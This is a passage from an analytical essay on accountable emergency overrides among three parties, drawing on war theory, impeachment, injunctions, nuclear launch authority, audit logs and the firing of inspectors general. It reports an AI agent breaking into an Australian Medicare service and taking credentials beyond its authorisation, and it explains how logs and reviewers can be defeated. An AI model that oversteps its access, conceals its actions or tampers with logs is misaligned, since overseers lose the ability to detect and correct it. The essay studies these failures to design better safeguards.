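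Weaker restraint can have advantages. In their theoretical paper *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, Smart and Sturm argue that politicians who value re-election less will act more on their own preferences, which helps voters identify the ones they disagree with. B and C face a similar trade-off. A strong incentive to protect its standing may keep a dishonest A well behaved for years, until it has a good chance of disabling B and C. They might learn more by watching how A handles temptations that they deliberately do not police, provided these really are small.

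### Trying a president who has left

Whether reviewers keep their authority over an official who has left office often depends on how the rules were drafted. The House of Representatives impeached Donald Trump for inciting insurrection on 13 January 2021, a week before his term ended. His Senate trial began on 9 February, after he had left office. His lawyers argued, as ABC News explained in *Trump impeachment*, that the Senate had no jurisdiction over a private citizen and could not bar him from future office because it could no longer remove him. Jamie Raskin, the House's lead prosecutor, replied that this would create a "January exception", under which a president could do as he liked in his last weeks.

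The Constitution does not directly settle whether Congress can try a former official, but most scholars who have studied the question closely think it can, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impeachment and Trial of a Former President*. The closest precedent is William Belknap, a secretary of war whom the House accused of corruption in 1876. He resigned moments before the House began voting, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Can Senate convict Trump now that he's out of office?* (2021). The House impeached him anyway, and the Senate decided that it could still try him. It then acquitted him, largely because many senators still doubted that it had the power to try him.

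Much the same happened in 2021. The Senate voted 56 to 44 that the trial was constitutional, and then 57 to 43 to convict, ten short of the required two-thirds. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, voted to acquit on the ground that Trump had left office, and pointed out that the criminal courts could still deal with him. Federal prosecutors charged Trump in 2023 over his attempts to overturn the election. They dropped the case after he won the presidency again in 2024, because the Justice Department does not prosecute a sitting president. A sanction from outside the relationship can therefore lapse if the offender returns to power before anyone imposes it.

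A, B and C could avoid the argument over jurisdiction by stating in one sentence of their agreement that a party remains answerable for its overrides after it leaves.

### Promises that expire when power shifts

Suppose B and C learn that next month's software update will give A a reliable way to lock them out. A might sincerely promise never to use it. Political scientists have studied this situation in wars between states, where there is often no enforcer to begin with. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that under very broad conditions two rational states can find a settlement both prefer to a costly fight. One reason they may still fight is that neither can bind itself to keep the settlement later.

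Suppose two states have 100 a year to divide for two years. A war in the first year would destroy a fifth of the total and give the winner the remaining 160. The declining state would win that war with a probability of 0.9, so it expects 144 from fighting now. By the second year, its chance of winning will have fallen to 0.2, and a war over that year's 100, which would again destroy a fifth, would give it an expected 16. The rising state can offer at most the entire 100 in the first year, and it would have no reason to offer more than 16 in the second. Peace is therefore worth at most 116 to the declining state, so it attacks in the first year.

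Both states would have preferred a deal that gave the declining state 150 and the rising state 50, since war gives them 144 and 16 on average. But the declining state would receive 50 of its 150 in the second year, when the rising state could refuse to hand it over. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, it could expect 48 in the second year. Peace would then be worth 148, so it would not attack. Powell (2006) proves in *War as a Commitment Problem* that, in general, if the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the once-weak side is certain to want to break its promise. The temporarily strong side foresees this and uses its strength before losing it.

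Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. In a joint-control agreement, the equivalent would be a concession on who holds the keys or approves updates. B could sell such a right for almost any amount of money and still regret it, because A could renegotiate the price afterwards. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states and warns of a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one nears building superintelligent AI.

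Fear that one of A, B and C will use its override later gives the other two a motive to abuse theirs first. B could declare an emergency, cut A off before the update, and honestly write in the log that it was protecting the agreement. The reviewers would then have to judge an act that B justified by what A might have done later.

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, discusses a paper in which Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro dispute how often this logic leads to war. Large, rapid shifts in power usually happen because a state arms itself, and an opponent that can see the weapons programme can threaten to attack unless it stops. On this view, preventive war becomes likely mainly when the opponent cannot tell whether a programme exists. If the same is true of joint control, being able to inspect every update before A installs it would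 make B and C safer, because they could object to the update and would have less reason to attack A on suspicion.

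## Acts that cannot be undone

Review can deter misuse of an override even when nobody can undo the act. Murder cannot be undone, yet hardly anyone would expect the number of murders to stay the same if the law stopped punishing them. The threat of prison can deter murder because courts still have the power to punish the murderer afterward, and he still has years of freedom to lose.

In the deterrence formula, neither the offender's gain nor his expected sanction depends on whether his victim can recover. But whether the act can be undone matters to him if undoing it would also take back his gain. Deterring the night manager from copying a customer's files took a sanction of about 111 because he would keep his gain of 100 even if the reviewers caught him. If they took back the 100 whenever they caught him, he would keep it only one time in ten, and a sanction of about 11 would be enough.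 A bank that reverses a fraudulent transfer therefore helps the victim and deters the thief. Sometimes the gain can be taken back even though the act cannot be undone. Many legal systems, for example, remove one motive for murder by stopping a killer from inheriting from his victim.

An irreversible act cannot be remedied, but sanctions can still deter it unless the gain or the harm exceeds the largest sanction the reviewers can impose. A schemer is tempted when the gain exceeds that limit, and an ordinary manager becomes careless when the harm does, because he considers the harm only up to the sanction he might face. Deterrence also sometimes fails. People tolerate a criminal law that prevents most murders rather than all of them, but B and C could not accept even one failure if the act would destroy all three organisations.

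Punishment is less effective at preventing honest mistakes. A manager who wipes the servers because he mistakes a routine backup for theft is not weighing a gain against a sanction. The threat of punishment can make him check more carefully, but some errors would get past every reasonable check. Michael Santoro, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van, and who then see one. He points out that the armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. A soldier who kills civilians after misreading ambiguous signals faces different consequences from one who acts knowingly or recklessly, which is fair to the soldier but does not undo the deaths.

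### The undo window

Later review can provide a remedy only if somebody detects the act, decides that it was wrong and reverses it before the undo window closes:

detection time + decision time + reversal time ≤ undo window

Suppose A's override deletes a shared database, and the three parties keep backups for 30 days. If B and C take 20 days to notice the deletion, 7 to decide what to do and 2 to restore the data, they finish with a day to spare. If they give A another week to explain itself, they lose the data. B and C can reduce this conflict between a fair hearing and an effective remedy by ordering that nobody overwrite the backups while they deliberate, or by restoring the data first and judging A afterwards.

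The others can usually reverse a changed setting long afterwards. If A alters a network rule, they can restore the old one as long as somebody has a record of it, though customers do not get back the hours of service they lost. Deleted data can be recovered only while a good backup exists. If A publishes the weights of an AI model, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run it, the release cannot be undone once a stranger has downloaded them, because A can take down the file but cannot delete the copies on other people's disks.

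Nobody can recall an intercontinental missile after launch, so there is no window for stopping the attack. A bomber crew can turn back for much of the flight, although its bombs may be just as destructive as the missile's warhead. The size of the possible harm is therefore a poor guide to the length of the window.

Sorting commands this way is useful but imperfect, since one command can have several effects. Suspending a customer's account is a change of setting, and A can restore the account in seconds. But if the customer is a hospital that needed the system that night, a patient may suffer permanent harm. Designers can weigh reversibility alongside other risks. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) scores each action that an AI agent proposes partly by how hard it would be to roll back, and sends riskier actions through stricter checks. Because the score is a weighted sum, an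 irreversible act that touches only one machine might still get a low total unless the engineers choose the weights with care.

### A measured delay

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long detection and notice can take. It was an unauthorised act by an AI agent, not an override, because nobody had declared an emergency and no agreement allowed the agent or its developer, OpenAI, to act alone.

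OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, and the model found a way into a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays the company's statement that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models were not authorised to access government websites in the way they did.

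The published dates differ slightly because of time zones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) puts the access on 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, puts it between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. In Australian dates, the sequence was as follows:

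| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare service | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the service | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

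OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to find the access and about another 29 to tell the agency. In that time, a 72-hour override could have run its full course 27 times. If the agent had deleted data and the agency had kept backups for only 30 days, the backups needed to restore it would have expired before anyone knew.

Some of the delay occurred because OpenAI emailed an address that the agency uses for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily inbox check. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. In that email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things its model had retrieved. Anyone who relied on the email might have left stolen credentials in use.

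The agency might have waited even longer without OpenAI's email, because its own systems had missed the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Even an incomplete early notice lets the victim protect its backups and change its passwords.

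*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties". Penalties for late notice could well shorten the 29 days, which were within OpenAI's control. They would do less to shorten the first 54 days, when the company apparently did not know what its model had done. OpenAI found the incident only because its agents' attack on another company, Hugging Face, had prompted it to review earlier training runs.

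An override that A declares openly should be discovered much faster, since the system can alert B and C at once. The Australian figures are a better guide to what would happen if A, or the AI system itself, took an undeclared action. They also come from a single incident, in which the developer eventually reported itself.

### The value of waiting

Since review comes too late to repair an irreversible act, A has to consider beforehand whether it can wait. Economists worked out the basic argument in the 1970s from decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of wilderness, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A government that keeps the forest this year can still build the road next year. If it builds now and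 then learns that people valued the forest more than it had thought, it can no longer save the forest. Waiting therefore has a value, which economists call quasi-option value, because the government can use what it learns in the meantime.

A's engineers face the same choice at two in the morning. Suppose they think there is a 0.8 probability that an emergency is real. If it is real, acting at once gains 10. If it is a false alarm, acting loses 5 if they can reverse it and 1,000 if they cannot. Waiting for confirmation would reduce the gain to 7 but keep them from acting on a false alarm.

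Acting immediately is worth 7 on average if the act is reversible (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5), but −192 if it is irreversible (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000). Waiting is worth 5.6 in both cases (0.8 × 7). The engineers should therefore cut the network connections immediately but wait before wiping the servers.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that businesses should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting. In the example, A's expected loss from delay is 2.4, the loss of 3 in a real emergency multiplied by 0.8. Confirmation lets A avoid the loss from a false alarm, which is worth 1 on average if the act is reversible and 200 if it is not.

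A decision-maker who works only with averages can easily miss this. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values choose irreversible acts too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. If a false alarm causes a loss of 20, acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 5.6, but A will act at once if it compares acting only with doing nothing. With these numbers, A makes this mistake whenever the loss from a false alarm is between 12 and 40.

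On the same figures, acting at once is better than waiting for the reversible act if the probability that the emergency is real is above 0.625. For the irreversible act, the probability has to be above about 0.997. No tired engineer can reliably tell 99% from 99.7%, which is a good reason to decide in advance what counts as sufficient confirmation. Santoro similarly argues that commanders should use doctrine and rules of engagement to settle the balance between missed threats and harm to innocent people, because people under fire judge it badly and inconsistently. He is writing about soldiers who overrule a targeting system, and he offers no measurements, but stress and missing information would affect A's night shift in much the same way.

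The manager's own incentives may also push him to act too soon. If he shares fully in the gains but can lose at most 10 from a false alarm, acting at once is worth 6 to him, slightly more than waiting, even when it is worth −192 to everyone together.

A should not always wait, because a delay can also be irreversible. If the intruder finishes copying the system, nobody can get the copy back. If stopping the theft at once gains 1,000, and stopping it after confirmation gains 700, then acting at once is worth 600 and waiting is worth 560, even if the act is irreversible. Waiting also does not help if no better information will arrive in time to act.

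Economists have found other exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for caution holds more widely than most of the field had recognised, but can fail when a decision-maker strongly dislikes benefits that vary from one period to the next. The argument is most secure for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to wipe a server.

A can often avoid the dilemma by taking a reversible step first. Disconnecting the data centre stops the copying and leaves the servers intact until B or C can be reached. A rule requiring consent before irreversible acts would then hinder emergency responses less than it seems to, because most emergencies probably require containment first.

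### Stopping harm before a trial

Courts have the same problem when a lawsuit may take years and one side is about to do something final. Their usual tool is the preliminary injunction, an order that forbids (or occasionally requires) an act until the trial is over. In American federal courts, the person asking for one must normally show a risk of irreparable harm, which a later award of money could not adequately repair. Felling an ancient tree might qualify. An unpaid invoice rarely does, but it sometimes can if the debtor is likely to be insolvent by the time of judgment. An offender's limited ability to pay is therefore also a reason to intervene early.

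In a 1986 case between two medical supply companies, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner expressed the test as a formula. A court should grant the injunction if P × H₁ is greater than (1−P) × H₂. P is the probability that the party seeking it would win at trial, H₁ is the irreparable harm to that party if the court refuses, and H₂ is the irreparable harm to the other side if the court grants the injunction. Suppose B wants to stop A from deleting shared records. B has a 0.3 chance of winning, deletion would cause B 1,000 units of irreparable harm, and a delay would cause A 10. Since 300 is greater than 7, the court should stop A.

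The Supreme Court has since adopted a stricter test. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off California, because the sound could injure whales and other marine mammals. The Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible, and that success at trial must be likely too. It added that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the groups' interests in any case, and it lifted the limits the Navy had challenged. B, with a 0.3 chance of winning, would probably fail this test, although some appeals courts have continued to accept a weaker case where the harm at stake is much greater. The stricter test protects people from orders based on speculation, but it gives little weight to an unlikely disaster.

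Federal courts also have an emergency procedure that resembles an accountable override. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order after hearing only one party if irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it. The party who obtains it must usually put up security to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. Unlike A's engineers, that party needs a judge's agreement, and the order generally keeps things as they are.

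An injunction works only if somebody learns of the act early enough for a judge to rule before it happens. B and C could get one in time to stop a deletion that A had announced for next month, but not an override that starts and finishes while they are asleep.

### Launching nuclear weapons

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. This is the clearest example of an irreversible act that others can review only afterwards. It is not strictly an override, because the president does not need anyone's consent, but several reform proposals would require joint control except in emergencies.

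Before ordering a nuclear launch, the president can ask his military leaders for advice, and he identifies himself with codes unique to him. As the Congressional Research Service explains, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers are required to obey only lawful orders, which is a partial check, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the arrangement to a 1948 policy and finds that it rests largely on tradition, although people often cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief as its basis. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that other war powers are subject to checks that this one lacks.

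The president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch mainly because the decision may have to be made quickly. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps 15. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, after allowing for detection, communication and the launch itself. Former CIA director Michael Hayden described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debate.

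The argument for waiting is powerful when the decision is whether to launch nuclear weapons. The United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and launching in response to any of them would have started a nuclear war. Submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could still retaliate, which reduces the risk of waiting. Some critics therefore want to give up the option of launching while enemy missiles are in flight, and others want a clearer option to respond later.

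Defenders of prompt launch reply that the president is free to wait, that he and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack, and that having both options helps to deter an attack. The deterrence argument is a serious objection to the calculation about waiting, which treats the probability of an emergency as fixed. An enemy that thought it could destroy the American command system before anyone responded might be more willing to strike, and even a small increase in that risk could outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms. But the defence also relies on one person reading the signals correctly within a few minutes. No president has launched on a false warning, which is reassuring, though the number of cases is small.

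The objection is weaker against limits on striking first, because the president may then have days to decide. Erin Dumbacher, of the Council on Foreign Relations, says presidential control was meant partly to keep rogue commanders from launching without authority, whereas reformers today mainly want to prevent an unwise first strike. Bills listed by the Congressional Research Service would restrict first use, commit the country to never striking first, or require the defence secretary to inform Congress of a launch order before obeying it if Congress has not declared war. Even supporters of reform agree that the president would have no time to consult Congress if missiles were already on their way.

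Deterrence is also an argument against restricting first use, which the United States has deliberately never ruled out. A requirement to consult Congress would make an American first strike less certain, which might encourage an enemy considering a conventional attack on an ally. Still, the president would keep the power to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and a threat of first use might be more credible if Congress backed it. Requiring the president only to notify Congress would give it less power than a veto, since members might learn of the order too late to stop it. Congress could impeach a president who struck first by mistake, but only if it could still meet after the enemy's retaliation.

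## How an override can remove the evidence, the reviewers or the sanction

An official can escape later review by losing a file, dismissing an investigator or signing a pardon. The deterrence formula doesn't distinguish between these methods, because it represents the whole chance of punishment as a single number, p. Reviewers can punish an abuse only if a record of it survives, somebody with authority reads the record and finds against the abuser, and the sanction takes effect.

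Suppose these steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. Their product, p, is 0.36, so deterring the night manager from stealing files worth 100 takes a sanction of about 278. A perfect log would raise p only to 0.4 and lower the sanction needed to 250. If B and C instead made sanctions take effect nine times in ten, p would be about 0.65 and the sanction needed would fall to about 154. If sanctions are capped at 200, only the second change deters him.

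### A log that shows tampering

The usual tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code called a digest. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a hash-chained log, the computer calculates each entry's digest from the entry itself and the digest before it. A's night might look like this, with invented three-character digests in place of real ones, which are often 64 characters long:

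| Entry | Event | Previous digest | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A declares an emergency | none | 7c1 |
| 2 | A cuts the outside connections | 7c1 | e42 |
| 3 | A copies a customer's files | e42 | 09b |
| 4 | A suspends the intruder's accounts | 09b | d55 |

If the manager changes "copies" to "checks" in entry 3, that entry's digest changes from 09b to, say, 5f8. Entry 4 still contains 09b, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the break. The chain can't reveal a change to the last entry, because no later entry contains its digest. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which presents a design for logging the actions of AI agents, tested edits at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone caught nine of them and missed the one in the last entry.

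A manager who controls the whole log can avoid detection by deleting entries 3 and 4, which leaves a valid log of two entries, or by rewriting entry 3 and recalculating everything after it. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) acknowledges this weakness in the system it presents, which screens AI-written plans for editing genomes. The released version puts the log and the program that verifies it under the same administrator, so it can detect accidents and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

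Both tricks fail if somebody else holds the latest digest, such as a note kept by B that the log had four entries and ended in d55. C needs a note too, because A could otherwise keep two versions of the log and show one to B and the other to C. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, the verifier never detected such a double history from the chain alone, but always detected it once the system had published digests externally.

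B's note protects only the entries that A had written by the time B received it. If the last digest arrived at two o'clock, A can rewrite any entry made later that night. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a digest on a blockchain after every 100 entries, which leaves a gap of 100 seconds between digests if the system logs one event a second. They project that this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. A, B and C probably don't need a blockchain, since they know one another and can agree in advance on who receives the digests.

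An older technique protects the log from an intruder who seizes the machine halfway through the night. The machine seals each entry with a secret key, uses a one-way calculation to turn that key into the next one, and erases the old key. The intruder finds only the current key and cannot recover the earlier ones to forge earlier entries. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property forward integrity in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a method that needs little computation and also stops the intruder from reading the earlier entries. But forward integrity assumes that whoever controlled the machine before the intruder seized it was honest. If A set it up, A may have kept the first key and could recreate all the others, so B or C should set it up.

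All these methods detect tampering but do not prevent it. If A wipes the log, B's digest proves that a log existed but cannot restore its contents. Keeping a full copy with B would preserve them, but B would then hold the data of A's customers. *Secure and Transparent Audit Logs with BlockAudit* (Ahmad, Saad and Mohaisen, 2019) describes a system that keeps copies with many parties, so that a corrupt insider would have to change most of them. The agreement could also treat a missing log as proof of abuse. That would remove A's incentive to destroy the log, but it would punish an honest A if an intruder wiped its disks.

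Cryptography cannot recover an event that was never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that they do not aim at completeness. Their system protects only the events that reach the recorder, so it offers no record of an action that bypasses it. They suggest that special hardware could let outsiders check that the approved recording software is running, but they leave this to future work and expect some risk to remain. The system also cannot guarantee that entries are trustworthy if a machine writes them after an attacker has taken full control of it. This is a serious gap for a decisive override, because the entries that matter most are those written after A has taken over.

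### Dismissing the investigator

A record also needs a reviewer whom the offender cannot dismiss. On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. Cox had demanded recordings of Nixon's conversations. The attorney general resigned rather than comply, and his deputy also refused. Robert Bork, next in line, dismissed Cox that evening.

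The refusals show that reluctant accomplices provide only limited protection, because a president who can work down the chain of command needs only one official to obey. If each of three officials had an independent 0.5 probability of obeying, he would find a willing one 87.5% of the time.

But the refusals made the dismissal a public scandal. Members of the House introduced impeachment resolutions, and within days Nixon agreed to hand over the recordings Cox had wanted. Less than two weeks after the dismissal, Bork appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, under rules that barred the president from removing him without the agreement of congressional leaders. Jaworski demanded more recordings. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to surrender them, and he resigned about two weeks later.

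Nixon had removed one reviewer, Cox, and left the others in place. The recordings still existed, Cox's staff still had their files, the courts had already ruled against Nixon once, and the opposing party controlled Congress.

In 1978, Congress created inspectors general to audit federal agencies and investigate misconduct from inside them. Presidents could still remove the inspectors general. Ronald Reagan dismissed all 15 on his first day in office in 1981 (Congressional Research Service, 2020), which appears to have upset members of both parties. After that, inspectors general kept their posts whenever a new president took office, until 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

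On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump removed at least 17 inspectors general. Cornett (2025), in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*, counts 18 affected agencies and finds that only two inspectors general remained in cabinet-level departments. Trump did not claim an emergency, but the removals show how quickly someone under review can remove many reviewers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the inspectors general learned of their dismissal from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

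By law, a president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump gave neither. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, and in September 2025 the federal judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law. But she refused to reinstate them, reasoning that they had not suffered the irreparable harm an injunction requires, because the president could give notice and remove them again 30 days later.

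Her reasoning is understandable if the loss is 30 days of employment. But 30 days might also be long enough for an inspector general to finish a report, share findings with Congress or secure evidence. Congress was entitled to the notice but was not a party to the case. A notice rule deters little if the president faces no penalty for breaking it and the court will not undo the dismissal.

### The argument over removal

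Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled six to three that the president may remove the commissioners at will, and overruled a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's argument that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so any official who uses that power must answer to him, and he can hold officials to account only if he can remove them. Texas Standard, a radio news programme, quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's conclusion that only then are officials accountable to the president, "and the President to the people."

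There is a serious accountability argument for letting a president dismiss inspectors general, because voters can remove a president but not an inspector general, and an investigator whom nobody can dismiss may be lazy, biased or abusive. The White House called the dismissed inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats". America First Legal, a conservative group, argued in a brief supporting the government that reinstating them would weaken accountability. Goldsmith (2025), in *Trump Fired 17 Inspectors General*, concluded that the removals were probably lawful because the notice requirement is probably unconstitutional.

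The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founders and later judges disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. A more specific objection is that elections hold a president to account only if voters know what his officials have done, and inspectors general are the people whose job is to find out. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* accepts that removal is a powerful tool of control, and therefore calls protection from it perhaps the best way for Congress to encourage independence.

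*Slaughter* did not settle how far Congress may protect more junior officials. The same day, the Court upheld protections for governors of the Federal Reserve, which it regarded as historically distinct. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the first trial judge to consider junior officers after *Slaughter* upheld their protections. In October 2026, the judge in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026) ruled that the dismissal of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan whom the department had removed without giving a reason, was unlawful. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that he reinstated her retroactively and awarded back pay up to the date she took another job.

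The inspectors general were still waiting in July 2026, when Reyes told both sides to prepare for the next round of motions. They may yet receive back pay, which would compensate them for their own losses but would not penalize the president or restart any investigation that stopped when they left.

Who replaces a dismissed reviewer may matter more than whether the dismissal was legal. Jaworski, who replaced Cox, had better protection than Cox did. In 2025, Trump chose the successors to the inspectors general he had fired, and the Senate confirmed a former adviser to the veterans affairs secretary as that department's inspector general. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) also reports that he replaced the Education Department's acting inspector general, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing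 an investigation into staff cuts. The law allowed this as long as the replacement already worked for an inspector general. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the removals, says inspectors general's staff fell by about 12% overall.

Goldsmith thought the "real bite" of a 2022 law was its limits on who could fill the vacancies, and he considered those limits constitutional. They can keep out complete outsiders but still allow a loyal insider to fill a vacancy.

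Two episodes are too few to explain why one inquiry recovered and others may not have. In 1973, the public was already following a single investigation into the president, while in 2025 the dismissals affected many offices at once and the president's party controlled Congress. A ruler who dissolves parliament also removes the legislature as a reviewer.

### Pardons, immunity and amnesties

Sometimes reviewers keep their jobs and prove the abuse, but the offender has put himself beyond punishment. The American president, for example, can pardon federal crimes, though a pardon cannot stop an impeachment and does not cover state crimes or lawsuits for damages.

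Whether a president can pardon himself is unresolved, because no president has tried it and no court has ruled. Supporters of the power note that the Constitution excludes only impeachment from pardons. The Justice Department concluded in a memorandum written four days before Nixon resigned that a president cannot pardon himself, because nobody may be the judge in his own case. Opponents add that to "grant" a pardon normally means giving it to somebody else, and that the Constitution expressly allows the prosecution of an official whom the Senate has removed. The case against self-pardon seems stronger, but an offender who thinks a self-pardon has an even chance of standing up in court will count only half of the expected federal penalty.

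A pardon from a friendly successor is safer than a self-pardon. Nixon did not pardon himself, but his successor, Gerald Ford, pardoned him a month after he resigned. The same memorandum suggested that a president could temporarily hand his powers to the vice-president, who would pardon him, and then take the powers back.

Pardons also weaken the threat of punishment for accomplices. In the earlier example, with even odds of success, a sanction of 22 was enough to deter a helper who stood to gain 20. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that the leader would pardon him after a failed attempt, the sanction has to be 111. The pardon can come years later. On the day he returned to office in January 2025, Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol four years before.

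Unlike a pardon, immunity prevents a prosecution from succeeding. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts, but none for unofficial ones. The majority feared that presidents who expected prosecution would hesitate to act, like the honest manager who fears the reviewers. The dissenters warned that a president could now abuse official powers for personal gain without criminal consequences. The decision also restricts the use of official acts as evidence when prosecutors charge a president over unofficial ones, so even a complete log can be partly unusable in court.

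Military governments have given themselves the immunity that the justices gave presidents. Chile's did so in 1978 with an amnesty covering most crimes committed since its 1973 coup. Argentina's generals passed one in September 1983, shortly before they gave up power. The new Argentine Congress annulled it within weeks of taking office, and a court convicted several of the generals in 1985. The next president pardoned them, but judges later threw out the pardons. Chile's amnesty lasted longer because Augusto Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998. Chilean judges eventually got around it by treating a disappearance as a kidnapping that continues until someone finds the victim, and so extends beyond the period the amnesty covered.

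A self-granted amnesty thus lasts only as long as those who granted it hold power. A, B and C could accidentally create a milder version if their agreement lets any two parties waive a sanction, because A could then escape one by persuading either B or C. They can prevent this by denying the accused party a vote. That can be difficult on a blockchain, where the validators facing a fine may also help decide whether the evidence against them is included on the chain.

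### What surviving evidence is worth

Even a perfect log of abuses provides only evidence, which does not guarantee punishment. Brazil came close to having such a log, because its military courts kept detailed files on political prisoners, including their testimony about torture. Lawyers and clergy secretly copied about a million pages, sent microfilm abroad for safety, and published their findings in 1985, a few months after military rule ended. But a 1979 amnesty already protected the torturers, and Brazil's Supreme Court upheld it in 2010.

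Foreign courts can sometimes review and punish abuses when domestic institutions cannot. In 2022, a German court sentenced a former Syrian intelligence officer to life imprisonment while the government he had served was still in power. The evidence included tens of thousands of pictures of prisoners who had died in custody, which a Syrian military photographer had smuggled out. The court could try the officer only because he had moved to Germany.

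Evidence that the offender cannot reach can also deter him if he thinks he may one day lose power. With a 0.9 chance of success, a prize of 100 and a ceiling of 200 on sanctions, the manager expects to gain 90 from a decisive override and to lose only 18. Suppose B keeps a full copy of the log abroad, and in each year after a success there is a 10% chance that the manager loses control and a court punishes him. At a discount factor of 0.9, the expected punishment after a success has a present value of about 95. His total expected loss rises to 103, which exceeds his expected gain and deters him. If the yearly chance is only 2%, his expected loss is about 46 and he goes ahead.

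The break-even point is a little over 7% a year. A manager who has already succeeded will try to push the chance below that by finding B's copies or making sure control never changes hands.

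## Sanctions the offender can block: results and cases from blockchains

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers jointly maintain, without a bank to hold the official copy. On a proof-of-stake blockchain such as Ethereum, the computers belong to validators, who each lock up a deposit of the blockchain's own currency (their stake) and vote on which block of transactions to add next. A larger deposit carries more votes. Once enough votes support a block, everyone treats its transactions as final.

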